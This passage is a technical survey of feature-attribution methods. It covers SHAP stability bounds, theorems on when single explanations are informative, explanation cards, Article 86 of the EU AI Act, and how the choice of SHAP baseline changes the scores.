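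Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and writing it exposed two inconsistencies in their original axioms. The four-line result assumes only the Rashomon property. Some of their numerical results also depend on axioms about how training works, and Lean cannot check whether those are realistic. For two equivalent features with a correlation of 0.95, one formula predicts that boosted decision trees will split on the dominant feature about ten times as often as on the other. In their simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth.

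To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They counted a data set as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this criterion, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable. Their introduction says the "most important feature" changes in 68% of data sets, but the survey did not measure that, since a swap between the 30th and 31st features would also count. The proportion was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones, partly because larger data sets have more pairs that could swap. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound, since 20 models can miss real instability. But when many pairs are checked, some with true rates below 10% will exceed the threshold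 by chance, so 68% could be too high or too low.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models, averages their global scores and reports a tie when the data cannot separate two features. In the example above, both features would average 0.5. With real data the averages are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst needs a statistical test. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error, and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

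The number of models required depends on how close the features are. In a German credit data set, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate for one pair from 40% to 0%. In a breast cancer data set, the most unstable pair still had a flip rate of about 30% with 25 models and needed 50 to reach zero.

A tie of this kind describes the training procedure, not the model that a bank has put into use. If the bank uses $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$, then changing $x_1$ alone has a larger effect than changing $x_2$ alone, and an auditor of that model would want to know that. With a fixed baseline and exact calculation, the scores for one prediction by one model are the same every time, so the theorem does not make that explanation unstable. Caraker and colleagues add that scores for individual predictions vary on average at least as much as global scores do, but this is also a comparison between retrained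 models.

### Limits on how far scores can move

Small changes to the input or the model do not have to cause large changes in the scores. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove upper bounds for methods that work by removing features, which include SHAP but not Integrated Gradients. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. For single-baseline and interventional Shapley values,

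$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x') \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\, L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert ,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance.

The proof bounds the change at each step of the Shapley calculation. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each coalition value by at most $L\lVert x - x' \rVert$, because the values of the absent features stay the same. Each marginal contribution therefore changes by at most twice this amount, and so does their average, the Shapley value. Combining the $d$ scores into one distance multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{d}$.

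For $2x_1 + 2x_2$, $L$ is $2\sqrt{2}$. If the input moves from $(3,1)$ to $(3.1,1)$, the bound is 0.8, but the scores change by 0.2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too loose, because they use the model's steepest slope anywhere. The bound gives no guarantee for decision trees, because their outputs jump.

With the conditional form, $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the absent features can change as the present ones change. For two normally distributed features with variance 1, the paper's formula gives $M = 0$ if the features are independent, about 1.5 if their correlation is 0.9 and about 5 if it is 0.99. Conditional scores can therefore be much more sensitive to the input when features are strongly correlated.

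Conditional scores are more stable than interventional scores when the model changes. If two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their interventional scores for the same input are at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ apart. The same bound holds for conditional scores even if the models are that close only on realistic inputs. For example, the models $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and $0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$ agree whenever the two features are equal. If the features are equal in all realistic inputs, then $\varepsilon = 0$ on those inputs and the conditional scores are identical. Interventional scores also use the mixed input $(1,-1)$, where the models output 0.2 and −0.2, so these scores can differ. Even a small difference can reverse the order of two features with similar scores.

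These bounds are consistent with the impossibility theorems. In the loan-term example, moving the requested term by a tenth of a year changes the score by at most a tenth of a point, yet the score still leads to the wrong advice for terms above 5.2 years. The bounds also guarantee only that similar models have similar scores. Very different models can have similar scores too, as the hypothesis-testing theorem implies.

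Requiring completeness reduces stability, which Lin and colleagues measure by how much errors in the coalition values can affect each method's scores. Among complete methods that keep every score between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions, the Shapley value is the least sensitive to these errors. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight and is not complete, is even less sensitive. With ten features, the total size of the errors in the scores is at most 0.45 times that in the coalition values for the Shapley value, and 0.06 times for the Banzhaf value.

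The user can also make scores more stable by changing the model. Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine-quality data and handwritten digits with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce $L$. Stronger weight decay made the Shapley values change less when the input changed. Limiting how sharply the model can vary may also help with interpretation, since *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that explanations of single predictions are informative only under assumptions about the model's robustness or simplicity.

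## The view that one explanation says little about a complex model

A score can be exact and stable and still reveal almost nothing else about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much the explanation of one prediction reveals about the model behind it. They conjecture that only simple models can have useful explanations for all their predictions. To prove a first version of this, they replace "useful" with a weaker mathematical condition called "informative".

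### What makes an explanation informative

Suppose an auditor knows only that a bank's model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees that ask at most three questions. The bank reveals the model's output $f(x)$ for one applicant, which narrows the candidates to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{ g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x) \} .$$

The bank then adds an explanation $E(f,x)$, such as the gradient or a list of SHAP scores. The remaining candidates are

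$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{ g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x) = E(f,x) \} .$$

An explanation is trivial if it rules out no candidate model. Explanations that only repeat the output are trivial, even if they are faithful to the model, and so are explanations that the bank makes up without looking at the model.

To be informative, an explanation has to do more than rule out a few candidates. It must leave a less complex class, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is a class's ability to fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the data distribution and flip a fair coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1. Then pick the function in the class that matches the labels best, and average the result over many draws:

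$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(z_i) \right] .$$

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has complexity 1, the maximum. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches with random labels cancel on average. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

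The gradient of a decision tree shows the difference between a non-trivial explanation and an informative one. A tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x$ therefore rules out only the trees with a split exactly at $x$. Moving that split very slightly gives a tree that is not ruled out and has the same outputs on the sampled inputs, so the remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set does.

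### Straight lines and wiggly lines

Gradients are very informative about straight lines. For example, the functions $wt$ with slopes $w$ between −1 and 1 all output 0 at input 0, so knowing the prediction there rules none of them out. With one test input $z$, drawn evenly from −1 to 1, the best line has slope 1 or −1, whichever matches the label, and achieves $|z|$. The average of $|z|$ is ½, so the class has complexity ½. Once the auditor knows the gradient, only one line remains and the complexity is 0.

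Now enlarge the class to include every differentiable function that stays within 0.02 of one of these lines. Two of its members are

$$t + 0.01\sin(1000t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -t + 0.012\sin(1000t) .$$

Both have output 0 and slope 11 at $t = 0$. But over the whole range, the first rises from about −1 to about 1, while the second falls from about 1 to about −1. The gradient at 0 depends almost entirely on the wiggles, so it can't be used to tell whether the model's output rises or falls overall.

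Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is never informative for such a class. They take any candidate $g$ with the right output at $x$, replace it by $f$ in a tiny ball around $x$, and join the two smoothly. The new function has the right gradient at $x$, but it still gives the same outputs as $g$ on the sampled inputs, because with probability 1 a small enough ball contains none of those inputs. The candidates with the right gradient can therefore fit random labels as well as the full set of candidates can. The same proof covers the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1.

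The gradient becomes informative if the model's slopes are bounded and cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Bounding the slopes alone is not enough. The second condition limits curvature, like the limit that determined how large a step the gradient could safely be used to predict.

These results are compatible with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that the gradient passes tests of sufficiently local behaviour. For $t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$, the slope of 11 correctly predicts that a step of 0.0001 raises the output by about 0.0011. For a step of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 1.1, but the actual rise is about 0.095. Bilodeau and colleagues consider steps as small as the model requires, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on inputs drawn from the whole data distribution, which almost never fall that close to $x$.

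### SHAP scores and deep trees

Günther and colleagues examine interventional SHAP scores, assuming they are calculated exactly. Although these scores compare $x$ with inputs from across the data, they depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$. This is because the value of the empty coalition is the model's average output, and the value of every other coalition is an average over inputs that share a feature value with $x$.

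With two continuous features, the inputs that share a feature value with $x$ form the horizontal and vertical lines through $x$. A randomly drawn input has probability 0 of landing on either line.

For example, let both features be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the input be $(0.5, 0.5)$. Model A outputs 0 everywhere. Model B outputs 0 if either feature is within 0.01 of 0.5. Otherwise, it outputs 1 if both features are on the same side of 0.5, and −1 if they are on opposite sides. The two models' outputs differ on 96% of inputs, but both models have an average output of 0 and output 0 whenever either feature is 0.5, so every coalition has value 0 and all the SHAP scores are 0 for both models.

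The proof for decision trees of unlimited depth uses the same freedom:

1. Draw any number of inputs and give them random labels.
2. Put each input in a box too small to touch the cross, and set the tree's output in the box to the label.
3. Adjust the output in some other region away from the cross, so that the average output returns to its original value.

A deep enough tree can contain all these boxes, so it can fit every label while keeping the same scores at $x$. The trees with the right scores therefore have a complexity of 1, the same as before the explanation, so the scores are not informative.

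The result also holds for additive models built from deep trees, because each feature's own function can still take almost any value away from that feature's value in $x$. Explaining a thousand inputs doesn't help, because the scores depend on a thousand crosses, which together still have probability 0. Anyone who reads a smooth curve from a plot of many SHAP scores is therefore assuming that the model doesn't jump between the plotted points.

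The proof requires continuous data. If a feature has only two values, a large share of inputs may have the same value as $x$, and the argument no longer works as it stands. The scores would still compress the model severely. Günther and colleagues point out that $d$ scores give only $d$ equations for $2^d - 1$ unknown averages. With 20 features, that is 20 equations for more than a million unknowns.

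Dependence between features can also make the scores uninformative. In one of their examples, the two features are always equal, the model's output is constant on each cell of a known grid, and the average output is known to be 0. All realistic inputs lie on the diagonal, but the interventional scores also depend on cells off the diagonal. Changing the model's outputs in those cells can therefore produce the required scores without changing its output for any realistic input.

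### What the scores reveal about shallow trees

A decision tree of depth at most $K$ divides the inputs into at most $2^K$ regions, called leaves, and its output is constant within each one. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores for such trees are informative once enough inputs are sampled.

By completeness, the scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output, so an auditor who knows the scores and $f(x)$ can calculate that average. A tree needs all its leaves to fit some sets of labelled inputs. It then has no leaves left to vary its output on other inputs, so its average output must fall within a narrow range. If the average calculated from the scores is outside that range, no tree with those scores can fit the labels, although some tree with output $f(x)$ at $x$ can.

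This argument uses only the sum of the scores. A bank that reported the average output and no scores would pass the same test while saying nothing about any feature. A limit on depth also does not remove all the ambiguity, since model B is a tree of depth 4 with seven leaves and has the same scores at $(0.5, 0.5)$ as model A. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and the shallow-tree result supports the claim that it is not sufficient.

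### Can an uninformative explanation still be useful?

The first half is more doubtful. Günther and colleagues conclude that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current methods unless the developer vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation, but several kinds of explanation seem to be counterexamples.

In an audit of a lender that must not use age, an exact nonzero interventional score for age proves a breach. Yet the score is uninformative if the model might be a tree of any depth, because the trees that use age can still fit any random labels. The auditor doesn't learn how many applicants the violation affects, since the model might use age only for inputs very close to the cross.

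Another comes from counterfactual explanations, which give an input that would have received a different decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant who has \$4,000 in a current account that the same application with \$14,000 would have succeeded. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions, because it specifies the decision at only one point. But an applicant who could move \$10,000 into the account today and reapply would have all the information they needed.

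They would reply that people rarely end up at exactly the stated point. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who plans to save the missing \$10,000 over two years. By then the applicant is 34 and may have a different income. The bank has promised nothing about an applicant with those details, so the definition does identify a real gap in the advice.

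It can also classify a fairly broad guarantee as uninformative. Suppose the bank guarantees that any balance above \$14,000 would also succeed if nothing else changes. Günther and colleagues prove that this guarantee alone is not informative among continuous functions. With several continuous features, the inputs it covers lie on a line, and a random input has probability 0 of falling on that line. The guarantee would still be useful to an applicant who can control the balance and hold everything else fixed.

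A counterfactual is informative, even for deep trees, if it is the nearest input with a different decision. No smaller change would then alter the decision, so the auditor knows the decision throughout a ball around $x$. Practical software searches for a nearby point but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. Knowing that smaller changes would fail also isn't what the applicant asked for, and it doesn't make the recommended change any safer.

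Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation should concern only the decision $f(x)$, not the rest of the model. They answer that every practical method probes the model at other inputs, so its explanations necessarily restrict how the model can behave there. They also argue that judging a method requires considering how its explanations relate to one another. These arguments give a good reason to study what explanations reveal about the rest of the model, but they don't show that every user needs that information. Someone who wants to compare one output with the output at a chosen baseline, as defenders of SHAP recommend, can still rely on the properties the axioms guarantee.

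The theorems are therefore strongest as an argument against generalising from one explained prediction to other people. A doctor who learns why a model flagged one patient cannot infer how it treats similar patients, unless the doctor knows something else about the model.

### Explanations with a guaranteed region

The provider can supply the missing information with the explanation instead of assuming a simple model. For gradients, Günther and colleagues propose reporting a radius around $x$ and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that the gradient with this added information is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, although the gradient alone is not. Random inputs sometimes fall within the radius, where the gradient and the limit together restrict the model's possible outputs.

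The 2026 paper by Günther and colleagues extends the remedy to SHAP. The provider reports a region $U$ around $x$ and, for each feature, a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ such that

$$|\phi_j(z) - \phi_j(x)| \le \varepsilon_j \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } U .$$

The average output is the same for every input, so completeness turns these limits on the scores into a limit on the output:

$$|f(z) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d .$$

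If the output at $x$ is 0.7 and the tolerances sum to 0.2, every input in the region has an output between 0.5 and 0.9. For models with outputs between 0 and 1, the explanation is informative if $U$ has positive probability and the sum of the tolerances is less than either $f(x)$ or $1 - f(x)$.

That threshold is easy to meet. With an output of 0.7, tolerances that sum to 0.69 would meet it, even though they rule out only outputs below 0.01. The region could also be too small to contain any real person. A user therefore needs to see the region's size and the tolerances, not just the word "informative". The proof again uses the limit on the output and the average, so a provider could convey the same information without mentioning individual scores.

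### Explanation cards in lending and medicine

Günther and colleagues propose presenting such guarantees on an explanation card, which accompanies the explanation and lists which conclusions are valid. Their example is a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice for a rejected applicant is to open a savings account and raise the savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid for higher savings as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision.

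This example is an easy case because the provider can read these limits directly from the splits of a single tree. A model that combines hundreds of trees has no single leaf to describe.

In their second example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease, and SHAP gives a 43-year-old patient's age a score of −0.22. The doctor might draw three conclusions that don't follow from this score: that patients of a similar age have similar scores, that the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53 if 53-year-olds have higher age scores, and that predicted risk generally rises with age.

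To test the first conclusion, Günther and colleagues plotted the age scores of a patient and the 50 most similar patients in the data. In a random forest of 100 trees with unlimited depth, even neighbours of the same or nearly the same age had scores with different signs. In a model built from 100 trees of depth 3, most patients around 43 had age scores between −0.3 and −0.1. This difference fits the theorems, but the plots are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the signs differ.

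Stable scores can mislead too. In the shallower model, age scores rose with age among one patient's neighbours, but increasing that patient's age alone lowered the model's output. This can happen because the other features' scores may also change with age, and a plot of age scores doesn't show those changes. For example, if ageing raises the age score by 0.1 but lowers the score for chest pain during exercise by 0.3, the output falls by 0.2.

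The SHAP card therefore adds a direct check. For each patient in the region, the software varies age while holding the other features fixed, and records how the output changes. Two dotted lines mark the extremes of these curves. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age, but if they are far apart, this is a sign that the plot does not reflect how the prediction changes. The plot can be read this way only where the model is nearly additive, and the card shows where this reading fails but does not correct it.

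The check relies on running the model, not on the scores, and it falls short of the guarantee in the theorem. The dotted lines come from patients in the data, so another possible patient in the same region could respond differently. The region may also be wide. On the card for one male patient, it covers ages 29 to 62, resting blood pressures from 112 to 160 and maximum heart rates from 120 to 202. Many doctors would not call all those patients similar. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it remains unknown whether the cards prevent the misreadings.

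### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Given their theorems, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act without additional information. They cite Article 86 in particular.

Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except for one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

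Whether a rejected applicant can rely on this right, set out in Article 86, before December 2027 is open to argument. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with the main duties for those systems, to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so Article 86 already formally applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not yet apply.

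Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules take effect is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The wording of Article 86 also makes it harder to draw legal conclusions from the theorems. The article requires an explanation of one decision and the system's part in it, and does not mention how the model treats other people. A bank might meet the requirement by describing what information the model used, what it recommended and how much weight a loan officer gave to the recommendation. A SHAP explanation could contribute to such an account even if it is uninformative in the mathematical sense. Applicants could also find an explanation unclear even when it is informative in that sense.

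The purpose of the right to explanation also supports the critics. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they do not know why a system decided against them. An applicant who suspects unequal treatment needs to know something about how the model treats comparable applicants, which a single explanation of a complex model may not reveal.

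Legal writers have described other limits. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical impact, because it covers only certain high-risk systems and EU data protection law already contains a similar right. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) reports that scholars dispute how effective the right can be, partly because complex models are hard to explain in terms people understand.

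The legal claim in the 2026 paper is more modest than the one in its predecessor. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help providers comply with Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. A bank could then use the card when writing an Article 86 explanation for an applicant. Article 13 has been postponed and will apply from December 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. European standards bodies are still drafting the technical standards that will guide compliance.

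## How much the choice of baseline matters in practice, and how to choose one

A doctor can learn from an explanation card how far a SHAP score applies, but the score still depends on the baseline. In principle, changing the baseline can change the scores by any amount, so only measurements can show how much they change in practice. Published results range from almost no change to no correlation between the two sets of scores, partly because researchers have run two different kinds of experiment. Some experiments draw new baseline rows from the same data set, which adds sampling noise but keeps the same intended comparison, while others switch to a different baseline, which changes what the prediction is compared with.

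### Sampling noise in the background data

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on each input with the same model, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. For each run they drew 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. The table shows their results with randomly drawn rows for an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Give Me Some Credit is a large set of loan records.

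| Data set | Inputs explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | Inputs whose top feature was not the same in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

A linear model shows how this noise arises. The score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - m_j)$, where $m_j$ is the feature's mean over the $K$ background rows. If the feature has standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in the data, then $m_j$ typically misses the true mean by $\sigma_j/\sqrt{K}$, and the score is off by

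$$\frac{|w_j|\,\sigma_j}{\sqrt{K}} .$$

With 100 rows, the error is a tenth of $|w_j|\sigma_j$, and with 1,600 rows it is a fortieth. Two features can swap ranks when the gap between their scores is not much larger than these errors. On the large loan data set, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600.

The scores themselves barely changed. For the models trained on those loans, scores computed with 100 random rows as the baseline differed from those computed with the whole training set by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average, where the output is a probability between 0 and 1. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had small, similar scores, so small shifts could reorder them. They did not measure the gaps between scores within individual explanations, but their suggestion fits the numbers. Someone who sees only a ranked list of features can't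 tell when the first and second are almost tied.

A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable ranking of features. The model gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, but over five runs, the loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the number of existing credits anywhere from second to eleventh. Most explanations were steadier. For the median applicant in the same data, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

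Some of the variation on the German data arose because the software evaluated only a fraction of the feature coalitions. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, and it evaluated at most 1,024 of them. Even when the background was the whole training set, the top three features differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. The diabetes data have only eight features, so the software could evaluate every coalition, and using the whole training set reduced the disagreement to about zero.

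Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the range of scores and ranks. This would reveal sampling noise, but explaining the 9,000 loan applicants just once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Repeated runs can also agree closely even when the baseline is wrong for the question being asked.

They tested K-means, an option in the SHAP software that replaces the background data with a small number of cluster centres. It gave nearly the same scores in every run. But for a decision tree on the large loan data set, the top three features differed from those based on the full training set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was random rows. A tree's output changes in jumps, so its average over 100 cluster centres can differ from its average over the original rows. K-means therefore removes noise by changing the baseline, and more repetitions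 would not reveal the change.

### Replacing one baseline with another

The largest measured effect of a real change of baseline comes from physics. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explained neural networks that predict the solutions of physical equations by dividing the output at one point among regions of the input. In one problem, Darcy flow, the input is a map of how easily fluid passes through each part of a porous material. They compared a baseline of zero with a baseline of that map's average.

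The two sets of scores were uncorrelated. With 1,024 regions, the median correlation was −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for a second problem, in which a substance spreads through a material and sticks to it. Estimation error cannot explain this, because Integrated Gradients scores, computed separately with the same baselines, had median correlations of at least 0.95 with the corresponding Shapley scores.

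The physical meaning of the baselines explains this. A region with zero permeability blocks the fluid, so under the zero baseline the regions around the explained point matter most, because they control whether fluid can reach it. Under the mean baseline, fluid can pass everywhere and the whole map contributes. For heat flow, where the inputs average close to zero, the two baselines are almost the same. The effect of changing the baseline therefore depends on how differently the model behaves at the two baselines, and a result for one application is weak evidence about another.

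Stiller and colleagues nevertheless report that the baseline had no meaningful influence on faithfulness, a common measure of explanation quality. At 1,024 regions, the faithfulness of their own method was 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the mean baseline for Darcy flow. To calculate it, they drew 10,000 random coalitions and checked how well the scores predicted each coalition's value:

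$$v(S) - v(\emptyset) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i .$$

Both sides of this formula use the same baseline. For the earlier model $2x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(3,1)$, baseline $(0,0)$ gives scores of 6 and 2, and the coalitions raise the output by the sums of their scores, which are 6, 2 and 8. Baseline $(3,-2)$ gives scores of 0 and 6, and the coalitions again raise the output by the sums of their scores, which are now 0, 6 and 6. Faithfulness is a perfect 1 in both cases, although the two baselines rank the features in opposite order. For any additive model, exact scores have a faithfulness of 1 with every baseline for which the coalitions' values are not all equal.

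A high value on this metric is evidence that the estimates are accurate and that interactions are weak. Researchers can use it to choose between estimation methods for a given baseline, but not to choose the baseline itself.

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) explained a model that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, using three baselines for the features of absent atoms: their mean, all zeros and all ones. Under each baseline, the estimated scores closely matched the exact scores, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.976 (1 would mean identical proportions). They call the scores robust to the choice of baseline on this evidence, but it shows only that the estimation method works with all three baselines, not that the baselines give similar scores. The scores may differ, since the coalition values varied about 30 times as much with the baseline of ones as with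 the other two.

Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, compared scores directly. Their method explains time series by scoring groups of related variables over stretches of time, and it fills in absent values with background means. They changed the background set ten times and found that the scores stayed similar, while KernelSHAP's varied most. This is evidence of low sampling noise, since new background sets change only the means, but it comes from one test input in each of four data sets. They also replaced the means with zeros or random noise, which lowered a quality metric by 4.0% and 4.8%, but they did not report whether the scores still agreed.

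That metric came from a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how much worse the prediction gets. The test has to replace what it removes with something, so it has its own baseline. Han and colleagues' experiments had already shown that the way a test perturbs the input can determine which method scores best.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared eight versions of the Shapley value on risk models. A baseline of zeros did best on a deletion test, though the differences were within the reported uncertainty. On an insertion test, which restores features in order of their scores, the best version took its background only from rows whose outputs fell within a particular range. None of the quality metrics was positively associated with how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt.

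The baseline affected how clear participants found the explanations. The odds that a participant called an explanation clear were 43% below average with a baseline of zeros, and 52% above average when the method drew each absent feature separately from the data. A baseline of means raised the odds of higher confidence by 49% compared with no explanation. No baseline made decisions more accurate, so neither clarity nor confidence is a good reason to prefer one baseline over another.

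### Black pixels and other blind spots

A single baseline can hide pixels that matter to an image model. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, even if the model recognises a beetle by its black shell. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee described this problem in 2020.

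A white baseline gives white pixels a score of zero. Blurring the image to make a baseline barely changes areas of even colour, so pixels there score close to zero. Averaging over many baseline images keeps any one colour from always scoring zero, but the software has to repeat the calculation for each baseline.

A black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero. That score is correct if the question is why the output differs from the output for a black image, because those pixels are the same in both images. But few people who ask why a model classified an image as a beetle have that comparison in mind. Similarly, in loan data, a baseline of zero debt gives an applicant without debt an attribution of zero for debt, even if having no debt secured the loan.

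### What each baseline is for

The main proposals answer different questions, so a user can start from the question.

| Baseline | Question the scores answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does each feature add compared with its absence? | Zero may be an arbitrary code or an impossible value |
| Mean | What do the feature's differences from the average contribute? | Often no real input has all the mean values |
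| Data distribution | Why does the output differ from the population's average? | Many model runs, sampling noise and unrealistic mixtures |
| Neighbours of $x$ | Why does the output differ from that of similar inputs? | Someone has to define "similar", and few rows may qualify |
| Inputs with the other decision | What separates this input from those with the other result? | Scores can be unstable, and finding suitable inputs may take a search |
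| Range of distributions | Which conclusions hold for every plausible population? | Exact calculation is hard, and the answer may be inconclusive |

A single baseline requires by far the least computation. With 1,024 coalitions, KernelSHAP needs about 1,024 model runs for one baseline and about 102,400 for 100 background rows. Stiller and colleagues use zero by default because it is the easiest to interpret, but they recommend a mean where zero is physically impossible, as with density. They distinguish the mean of one input, which preserves that input's total, from the mean over the training data, which gives a more typical input. In tabular data, zero is a sensible choice only if it means absence for every feature.

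A data distribution is a suitable baseline for questions about a population, such as why an applicant's risk is higher than that of applicants in general. The user still has to choose the population. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the scores differed depending on whether the baseline was all applicants or only accepted ones, and both comparisons were legitimate.

### Baselines close to the input

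Neighbourhood SHAP, a method by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, gives nearby rows more weight, so its scores compare a person with similar people. It may avoid the main impossibility theorem, which does not apply if the whole baseline lies inside the neighbourhood in question, but that doesn't prove that the scores work.

Let the input be 0, the neighbourhood run from −1 to 1 and the baseline be 0.5, and compare

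$$-0.8t \qquad \text{and} \qquad t - 3\max(0,\, t - 0.2) .$$

Both models output 0 at the input and −0.4 at the baseline, so the feature scores 0.4 in both. But increasing the feature slightly from 0 lowers the first model's output and raises the second's. The score reliably indicates local behaviour only if the model is nearly linear between the input and the baseline. Dividing each score by $x_j - b_j$ then approximates the model's slope in that feature.

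For the theorem not to apply, a user would also have to discard every row outside the neighbourhood, and few rows would remain when there are many features. If ten independent features are spread evenly over their ranges and the neighbourhood covers a tenth of each range, only about one row in ten billion falls inside it. The user would have to generate artificial neighbours, and could just as well run the model on them and look at the outputs.

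### Inputs that received the other decision

A rejected applicant often wants to know what separates them from people who were accepted. One approach is to use only accepted applicants as the background data. Another is to find a changed version of the applicant's own input that would be accepted, and use that as the baseline.

The second approach has an advantage if the changed version differs in only one feature. In the loan model $x_1 + x_1x_2$, the applicant at $(1,1)$ has a risk score of 2. With the baseline $(0,0)$, arrears score 1.5 and debt scores 0.5. Suppose a search proposes $(0,1)$, the same applicant without arrears, whose risk score is 0. With that baseline, debt scores 0 and arrears score 2, which is exactly how much clearing the arrears would lower the risk score. This advantage disappears if the changed version differs in several features that interact.

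Both approaches had drawbacks in the tests by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. Selecting rows by their output concentrated the scores on few features, and the scores changed clearly when an input crossed the decision boundary. But they were the most sensitive to small changes in the input, and the odds that participants found them clear were 32% below average. The search spread the scores over many features and was also unstable. Its results depend on the distance measure and on which changes count as plausible, and it may find a different alternative for a slightly different applicant.

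### Intervals over a range of distributions

Sometimes we know which population to compare against but are unsure how its features are distributed. For example, a bank may want to compare an applicant with future customers, whose characteristics it can only estimate. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues propose calculating the lowest and highest score each feature can get over a range of distributions.

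Their example is a model with three features, each 0 or 1, that accepts an input if at most one feature is 1. The features are independent, and $p_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ is 1. At the input $(0,0,0)$, the score of feature 3 is

$$\phi_3 = \frac{p_3}{6}\,(3p_1 + 3p_2 - 4p_1p_2) .$$

Swapping the indices gives the formulas for the other two features. With $p_1 = p_2 = \tfrac12$, the scores depend on $p_3$ as follows.

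| $p_3$ | Score of feature 3 | Scores of features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.146 each |
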